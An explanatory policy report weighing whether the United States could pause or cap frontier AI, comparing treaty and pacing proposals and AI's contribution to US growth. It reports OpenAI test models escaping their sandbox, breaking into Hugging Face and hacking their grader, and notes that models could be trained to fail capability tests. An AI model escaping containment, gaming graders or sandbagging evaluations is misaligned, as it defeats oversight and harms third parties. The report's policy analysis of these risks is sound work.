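# Could the United States pause frontier AI, or sign a treaty limiting it, while AI is a leading economic advantage?

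## What a pause or treaty would mean, and where governments stand

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do that work, and the best known are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta). Their Chinese competitors are some months behind. A pause would be a temporary halt, by one or more countries, to the development of more capable models. People could keep using existing models during it. Pacing, which became the dominant term in the debate in 2026, is broader. It means any deliberate slowing of frontier development, whether or not it ends in a halt.

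Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have called for a pause in frontier AI or a treaty limiting it. Neither the United States nor China has so far accepted a limit on how far or how fast its developers may advance AI.

### How developers build a frontier model

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text and other data through the model while thousands of chips, working together, adjust the weights until the model predicts that data well. This stage is the most expensive and time-consuming, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains, and it gives the model its basic capabilities. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and keep working on long tasks. During use, which engineers call inference, the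 weights stay fixed and the chips compute answers to people's requests.

Training and inference both use compute, the computing power supplied by specialized chips in data centers. People who want to limit AI from outside focus on compute because it is the most physical of the ingredients. A researcher can memorize a better training method and take it elsewhere, and data can be copied in an afternoon. A frontier training run needs a very large number of chips, which only a few firms in the world can make, and buildings with an industrial supply of electricity to house them.

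In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models, for perhaps ten years, and instead produce "inference-only" chips, which run existing models well but are of little practical use for training new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the group, described the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. The case for its feasibility rests on the scale of training infrastructure and the near-monopolies in the chip supply chain. As the proposal also points out, today's leading chips can both train and run models, so an observer who finds a large data center learns that somebody could train a model there, but not whether anybody is doing so.

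So many people want to slow or stop frontier AI development now because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with progressively less human involvement. The end point would be a system that could design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that no one has reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable, but it also reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives a model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The best Claude model made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and a newer one made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four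 times faster.

Anthropic made these measurements of its own product, and the results are strongest where someone else has already set the goal. Its staff still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to AI. That is far below a factor of 52, as one would expect when one step speeds up dramatically but the steps around it are slower. Even so, the pace doubled in a year, which is faster than governments usually negotiate.

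### Four forms of restraint

People use "pause", "slowdown" and "treaty" loosely, so they often argue about different policies without realizing it. This section distinguishes four arrangements because each would require something different from the US government.

The simplest option is a pause by one country. The United States could forbid its own companies to train models beyond some point without any other country's agreement, but the ban would not bind anyone in China. American officials have already shown that they can restrict AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Those interventions restricted access to finished models, whereas a pause would have to restrict the training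 of new ones.

Companies could instead come to a voluntary understanding with one another. In early September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for one: their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, calls on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework at once. Such an understanding could come into force quickly, and it could fall apart just as quickly, because a company that walked away would face no penalty beyond embarrassment. There is a legal worry too. Competitors who jointly agree to hold back a product look rather like a cartel, and the talk of an antitrust waiver has drawn objections of its own. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained in Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind such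 a waiver. (A single company that delays its own training run, as Anthropic has done, needs no understanding with anyone. Press and commentators often call that a pause as well.)

A political commitment is a promise between governments that creates no legal obligation. Leaders can announce one at a summit without a legislative vote, and their successors can drop it. The incident-reporting hotline that the White House has moved to establish with China would be an example, although it would not limit AI development.

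A binding treaty creates obligations under international law. To join one, the United States ordinarily needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the vote comes after years of work on definitions, inspections and the terms of withdrawal. A country can still leave a binding treaty, as the United States did in 2019 when it withdrew from the treaty it had signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown in the AI race could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

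### From the 2023 letter to a statement from inside the companies

The public argument began in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In 2025 a new letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it, conditions that might take decades to meet or might never be met. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories and described the coalition as bipartisan. Neither letter led the laboratories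 to halt development.

Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off the usual safeguards to see how far they could go. The models were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), they got onto the internet, coordinated through an improvised message board, and between July 11 and 13 entered Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private code. An unreleased research model did most of this. OpenAI says the models had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test they were taking.

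OpenAI detected the activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on July 21. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed models reaching the open internet as early as late May. In August, the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and called the incident a "warning shot".

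A sceptic can fairly call the episode a failure of laboratory security, because the engineers removed the safeguards themselves and the containment leaked. The obvious remedy is better containment, which OpenAI has promised along with closer monitoring. But the harm came from a model that the company had never released, during a test, so a rule that covered only the release of models would not have applied. This matters when deciding which stage of development a limit should cover.

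A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the frontier companies published a very short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request is that the US government support international work on the technical and institutional tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

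The researchers want governments to be ready to slow AI progress. Their statement does not call for a pause and would not slow today's models, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains. The statement also does not specify a threshold, a date, an inspecting body or a treaty.

It made news because of who signed it. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) captured on the first day has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them (267) anonymous. Fortune (2026) reported that the count had passed 1,300 by September.

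The signatories agree on less than readers might assume from how many signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes personal comments beneath the statement from people who signed for quite different reasons. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" that the world must slow to survive.

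The letter drew such a broad group of signers partly because of its wording. thezvi, who warmly endorses it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the wording let people sign who saw a case for preparing but not yet for acting. That seems right, so the list of signers is good evidence that many people who build these systems want the option of slowing down, but not that they would back any particular slowdown. The companies were similarly careful in their replies. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI posted that "at some point in the future" AI development may speed up so much that the world will need to pace it.

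### The position in early December 2026

In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about AI's dangers. Within days, Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had all said that AI development needed to slow. That month OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to focus on safety.

On November 30 both leading companies went further. Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for federal legislation to govern the pace of AI, while repeating that he considers stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in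 control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The two companies differ over who should decide. Amodei wants Congress to decide, while OpenAI's plan relies on standards that laboratories agree among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan assigns governments no specific role and leaves open who would verify compliance.

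The steps that companies have taken alone have already raised doubts about verification. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its delay had happened, since the company is the only source for both the old date and the new one. The post accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the objection still applies to voluntary delays in general, and OpenAI raises the related problem that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

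Governments have moved much less. Nautilus reported this autumn that Washington and Beijing had both refused to slow AI through regulation. President Trump resists restraints that might make the country lose its edge over China. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic". So none of the four forms of restraint is in force. There are a hotline, unilateral delays by individual companies, and two rival proposals for wider restraint.

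### The country with the most to lose

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as one in which two parties would do better if both cooperated than if both defected, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two AI companies might both prefer a slower, safer race, but each will keep racing for fear that the other will. The US government can in principle solve this for American companies by imposing the same limit on all of them at once, but there is no world government to do the same for countries.

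American consent matters most because American companies lead in AI. If every other country signed a treaty and the United States did not, the most capable models would keep improving much as before. But the American government regards AI as the country's main economic lead, so a pause or treaty would mean restraining the industry in which it believes it has the most to lose. Its fear of losing that lead is understandable because the lead is small. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which is why he describes a six-week delay as substantial.

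The belief that slowing down would forfeit the American lead may be partly mistaken. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models and borrow methods that American laboratories have already proven. If so, an American slowdown would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy, and the United States could slow down alone without necessarily losing its lead. Restricting American companies' compute would still use up a chunk of that lead, according to the same analysis. Whatever the lead's true size, an American president will decide based on what he believes it is worth. Chinese leaders have reason to distrust a freeze at today's positions, since it would leave their country second.

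## Deciding what to limit

How much either government would give up under a freeze depends on what the freeze limits. A level cap bans building models above a fixed amount of training compute or level of capability. A speed limit lets models keep improving but restricts how fast. Milder proposals ban only particular uses, or take effect only if a danger sign appears. Inspectors would have to look for different things under each proposal. This matters as much as strictness, because neither the United States nor China will rely on a limit if it can't tell when the other has broken it.

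### A cap on training compute

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and that might stay in force for decades. The treaty would limit the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication, in each training run.

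Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer would need approval from the coalition's authorities for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the authorities would monitor the run. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval.

The upper threshold would also work as a pause, because it is lower than the amount of compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but nobody could train a new model on the same scale. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would do massive harm.

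Inspectors cannot count arithmetic operations from outside a building, so the draft controls the chips that perform them. Member countries would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor what the chips do. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inside a monitored facility, inspectors would first have to determine whether the chips were running existing models, which would remain legal, or training new ones. They would need continuing physical access to do this until engineers had developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

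A private cluster of the largest legal size, 16 H100s, would pass 10²² FLOP, the threshold for seeking approval, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the outright prohibition at 10²⁴. This assumes that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round figure for illustration, which gives the cluster 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The prohibition is therefore hard to break on a single unmonitored cluster. However, a developer could easily pass 10²² without seeking approval, and the authorities would probably find out only if somebody told them.

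Even a well-enforced compute cap loosens over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations, so 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a more capable model each year. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. After three years, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, more than five times what gpt-oss-120B took. The draft allows members to change the thresholds. But to lower them sensibly, they would have to agree on how much training methods had improved, and each reduction would bring smaller companies and university laboratories under supervision.

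For this reason the draft also restricts research. It would forbid work that advances frontier AI, including certain machine learning research, and work that could defeat the agreement's verification methods. The compute cap depends on these research limits, but research is much harder to observe than compute. A researcher can sketch a better training algorithm on a whiteboard and test it on the few chips that the agreement lets anyone own. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, and it is hard to think of anything better.

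The agreement would take effect in stages, building up to the full set of limits. Some staging is unavoidable because inspectors cannot monitor chips that nobody has found. Scher and colleagues believe the full version would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective the longer governments wait.

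### A cap on what models can do

If better algorithms undermine a compute cap, an alternative is to limit capability directly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban would allow today's models and a good deal of further progress. Its weakness is that somebody has to establish, before a company finishes building a system, that it would be uncontrollable, because in the sponsors' view it would be too late afterwards.

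Under the last of the five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November 2026, regulators would block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this conditional limit to caps on computing power. He doesn't propose values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models.

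A capability threshold stays valid as algorithms improve, because it is based on what a model can do, but the tests used to measure it become outdated. Once models answer nearly every question on an exam correctly, the score can no longer distinguish a model slightly past the threshold from one far past it. Testers then need a harder exam, and governments need to agree on where the old threshold falls on the new scale. Developers normally want high scores, but a developer close to a legal cap would benefit from a low one, and could train its model to fail at the skills being tested.

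On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that avoids part of this problem. It is based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of one) in a long text, the tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next, and then averages −log *p* over the text. This average is the log-perplexity, and lower values mean better prediction. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

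The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test text, which comes from its internal code. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they would be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that he extrapolated this range and that it is not the ceiling he wants.

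Under Pachocki's plan, developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. One example would be developing a successor to the current systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. He did not say where the first limit should lie or when it should take effect, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted.

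Perplexity has an advantage over an exam because it can keep falling long after a model has answered every question an examiner can think of. But Pachocki himself lists serious defects. Developers train and test on different data, so their figures are not comparable. Nobody knows the lowest achievable value. Letting a model reason at length before it answers makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Exame adds that the training that follows pretraining can do the same. A perplexity limit would in effect cap pretraining and leave developers free to improve their models in every other way. An inspector would also need access to the model and a secret text on which no developer had trained.

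### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei's milder proposals have a different purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines pacing as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and giving outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so. Training would continue. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Current models do show the relevant faults, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

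Two developments changed his mind about the timing. The first is that AI now helps build its own successors, which he says has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that are more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

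His September plan has three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on common standards with their governments' help, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. For the last step he described four possible agreements, which *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, lists from most to least feasible. In the first, governments would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI. In the second, they would agree to test models before release, and in the third, to put a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In the fourth, they would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

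In November Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he ever came to think they couldn't. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also sets a condition on milder slowdowns, which must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

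thezvi makes the best criticism of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The first reason counts against a pause without China but has little force against one that includes it, so thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The question is fair because the answer determines what negotiators could achieve. If the obstacle is getting China to take part, better verification might remove it. If Amodei would keep building even with China bound by the same rules, because he trusts his company to do it safely, better verification would not help, and the argument is about whether that trust is justified. According to thezvi, Amodei's essay does not explain why he holds that belief or how he would discover that he was wrong.

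None of the three reasons really shows that a pause is infeasible, either. The argument for that is the usual diplomatic one, that countries are unlikely to cooperate. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that a slowdown was possible in theory, but that the cooperation it required was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

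In September Amodei argued that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each side's deterrent. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each side could count missiles, which are large objects, but people have not agreed on what to count when measuring the rate of self-improvement.

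The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and found that researchers disagree even about whether AI progress has sped up. According to Anthropic's measurements, its recent Mythos models started a steeper trend in capability, but Epoch AI, an independent research group that tracks AI progress, saw no recent acceleration. If a treaty had already limited AI progress to its 2025 rate, Anthropic's measurements would have suggested a violation and Epoch AI's would not.

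Amodei's November proposal avoids this problem by setting a waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. In the meantime, the company could use the model for safety work, and the waiting rule would not prevent it from selling the model or doing capability research with older ones. The proposal is meant to limit full recursive self-improvement, and Amodei accepts the use of AI to assist human developers.

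The rule would have a greater effect as development sped up. If a company takes six months to build each generation, a 90-day wait adds at most 50% to that time. If AI cut the work to one month, the same wait would lengthen the interval between generations from one month to four. A company that needed each model to build the next could complete no more than about four generations a year under a 90-day wait, or six under a 60-day one, however fast its technology. The rule would therefore limit runaway self-improvement while delaying companies comparatively little today.

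Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that it is 14 days and might grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks. At the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, six waits would total twelve to eighteen months, which reaches the lower end of the year or two that he says would make a large difference. Both totals overstate the delay, because older models would continue the research during each wait.

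The rule's larger gap is that it limits how often a company may move to a new generation of AI, but not how much each generation may improve. A company could use more computing for each generation and reach the same capability in fewer generations. It could also make many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly" more capable. Defining "significantly" would require the same tests that make capability caps difficult.

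An inspector would need to see inside the company. From outside, nobody can tell whether engineers are using a new model to improve its successor or to fix security holes. The safety exemption makes the distinction harder to draw, since a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in the company, with an office, a badge and a company laptop, like the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI promised to follow. Thezvi reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, in order to protect trade secrets. Chinese inspectors would presumably get less access to an American laboratory than these evaluators do.

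### Tests and narrow bans

Mandatory testing would restrict less, because a company could train any model and sell those that passed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had already asked for such testing in June, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Inspection would be comparatively easy, because a developer would have to submit a model for testing before releasing it.

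But a test at release comes too late to prevent accidents inside the company, like the Hugging Face attack. Under Amodei's November principles, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. This would make the rule more useful, but breaches would be harder to notice because an outsider may not know that the model exists.

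Companies and models can also game the tests. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game, and says that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. Amodei notes that the agents in the July attack tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. A passing score from such a system is weak evidence that it meets the standard. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that regulation would have less power without scientifically valid tests.

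Bans on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons or helping users make them, would leave nearly all commercial AI untouched. Amodei considers them the most feasible form of agreement. Neither government would have to give up anything it openly wants. Outsiders can test a public model by asking it for forbidden help and seeing whether it refuses, but they can't test a copy that a military laboratory runs in private with the safeguards off. These bans also wouldn't slow recursive self-improvement, which is the reason most supporters of pacing want a limit.

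### A limit that waits for a trigger

Under all these proposals, governments would accept some restriction before they know how far AI can automate its own development. IFP would make the restriction depend on how far that automation has gone. It says "pacing" could refer to many policies, and defines it in two parts. Experts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff out of that activity. The company could move them into research that makes further automation safer, including work on society's defences, or into wider use and new applications of existing models.

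Suppose a company with 100,000 chips, 40,000 of them running automated research, crosses a threshold. (The numbers are invented.) Under IFP's scheme, it might move 10,000 of the research chips to safety research and 15,000 to serving customers, and keep the other 15,000 on automated research, so no chips would sit idle. IFP thinks that under such a rule AI could still improve much faster than it does today, and that innovation as a whole wouldn't have to slow.

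A threshold is politically attractive because people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. Those who think full automation is decades away lose nothing by agreeing to a threshold they never expect a company to reach, while those who expect it by 2028, as leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated, get a commitment in advance. IFP also wants any early measures to be worthwhile even if the danger never materialises, and to avoid penalising the more cautious companies and countries.

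But IFP has not yet specified the thresholds. Its open questions include which activities to pace, where their resources should go, and how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential. A threshold is useful only if someone can detect in time that a company has crossed it, and the evidence would be mostly in the company's own records. That is why IFP's first recommendations are for more transparency about automated research.

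Compliance would also be difficult to observe. In the example above, the data centers use about as much electricity after the change as before. Inspection under the MIRI draft starts with monitoring whether chips are training or running models, but an AI doing research inside the company and a chatbot serving a customer both run on inference, so the inspector would also have to know what the work is for. And because IFP refers to incentives, a company that valued the research more than the reward could decline to move anything without breaking a rule.

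The table compares the options, roughly from strictest to mildest. The last column is a judgement about what an outside inspector could notice.

| Option | What it restricts | What it leaves to the economy | How observable a breach is |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: compute and chip limits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Existing models, small training runs, and medium ones with approval | Good for large clusters, poor for small ones |
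| MIRI draft: research restrictions | Work that advances frontier AI or defeats verification | Applications of existing models and most other research | Poor; depends heavily on interviews and whistleblowers |
| Casar–Sanders ban | Superintelligent AI, permanently | Everything short of superintelligence | Poor; no agreed test, and detection may come too late |
| Pachocki's perplexity ceiling | Models that predict text better than an agreed limit | Existing models and improvements made after pretraining | Fair with access to the model and a secret test text; otherwise poor |
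| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to build its successor for 60 to 90 days | Training, sales, safety work, and research with older models | Fair with evaluators inside the company; poor from outside |
| Testing before release | Release of models that fail | Models that pass, and all development before release | Good for public models, poor for internal ones |
| Bans on narrow uses | Uses such as making biological weapons | Nearly all commercial AI | Good for public models, poor for secret state programs |
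| IFP's conditional scheme | Nothing at first; risky automated research once a company crosses a threshold | Everything at first; later, more computing for existing models and new applications | Poor from outside, since total computing barely changes |

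## Estimating what the United States would give up

Most of the limits in the table above would leave existing models in use, so the United States would give up only part of what AI adds to its economy. Economists disagree about how much AI adds. Gizmodo reported that Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, attributed 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information processing equipment and software. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth that year.

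These economists were looking at much the same boom. Their answers differ largely because they covered different periods and treated imported chips differently.

### How much AI adds to growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports when calculating it. In an example from Hannah Rubinton of the St. Louis Fed, reported by ColoradoBiz, a store that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000 adds roughly $500 to American GDP. Similarly, if a hypothetical company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers, American GDP rises by about $4 billion.

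The national accounts do not report AI as a separate category. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve Board staff, therefore estimates AI's contribution to growth from broader categories. It adds up software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, and subtracts net imports of computers and parts. A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. If computer equipment were 2% of GDP and grew by 5% in a quarter, it would contribute 0.1 percentage points in that quarter, or 0.4 at an annual rate. Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the categories include much that is unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers.

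The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and AI-related investment contributed about 0.73 percentage points of that after subtracting imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, it contributed 0.75 points before subtracting imports but only 0.14 after, because companies bought so much foreign hardware.

Expressing such figures as a share of growth can mislead, because AI's share looks biggest when the rest of the economy is doing badly. Growth in the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2%, according to the latest official data, which Brown (2026) charts in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. AI's contribution of 0.14 points would be about 70% of that, while its much larger contribution of 0.73 points in the following quarter was about 35% of growth. The same effect helps to explain Furman's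 92%.

Comparing whole years smooths out some of this. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley 2026), an analysis for the Dutch bank ING, covers the year to the second quarter of 2026. The broadest category of technology investment, which includes photocopiers and medical instruments, accounts for 50% of growth. Counting only computers, related equipment and software gives 44%, and subtracting net imports lowers this to 36%. Knightley rounds that to about a third because some of the spending would have happened without AI. This seems the most reasonable figure available, and is close to the Federal Reserve staff's estimate for early 2026.

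Growth has since sped up. Brown reports that the Commerce Department's November revision raised third-quarter growth to 4.3% from a first estimate of 3.4%, partly because of stronger AI and software investment. Even in the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment was rising at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). AI-related capital spending has grown by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020, compared with about 1.5% in the 1990s internet boom, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*.

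### Sales, users and productivity

These estimates measure data center construction and provide little information about what people earn or save by using AI. The American advantage in those gains is much harder to find.

The best view of a developer's income comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, but still made an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares. Auditors check the annual accounts in an American prospectus but ordinarily not the half-year ones, so these 2026 figures are probably unaudited. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens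 books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially in June, so outsiders cannot yet make the same comparison for OpenAI.

Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in about $46 billion, or 0.15% of a $31 trillion economy. Revenue isn't the same as a contribution to GDP, and customers may gain far more from Claude than they pay for it. But by this rough measure, one of the two best-known American developers is still a small part of the economy, even after rapid growth.

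Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that 55% of Americans and 37% of American workers were using generative AI in August 2025. Bank data that Knightley cites suggest that only 2–3% of households pay for it, typically $20 to $30 a month. More firms are adopting AI too, but Soto and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that firms don't use it much, even where many report using it.

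Soto and colleagues also compared productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. They found no clear change in the three groups' productivity trends, although experiments consistently find that AI tools make individual workers faster. One possible reason is that other steps in production have not sped up. If a programmer writes code in half the time but testing, approvals or sales take as long as before, the firm may not produce much more. Earlier general-purpose technologies took years to show up in productivity statistics, so a gain from AI may still appear later.

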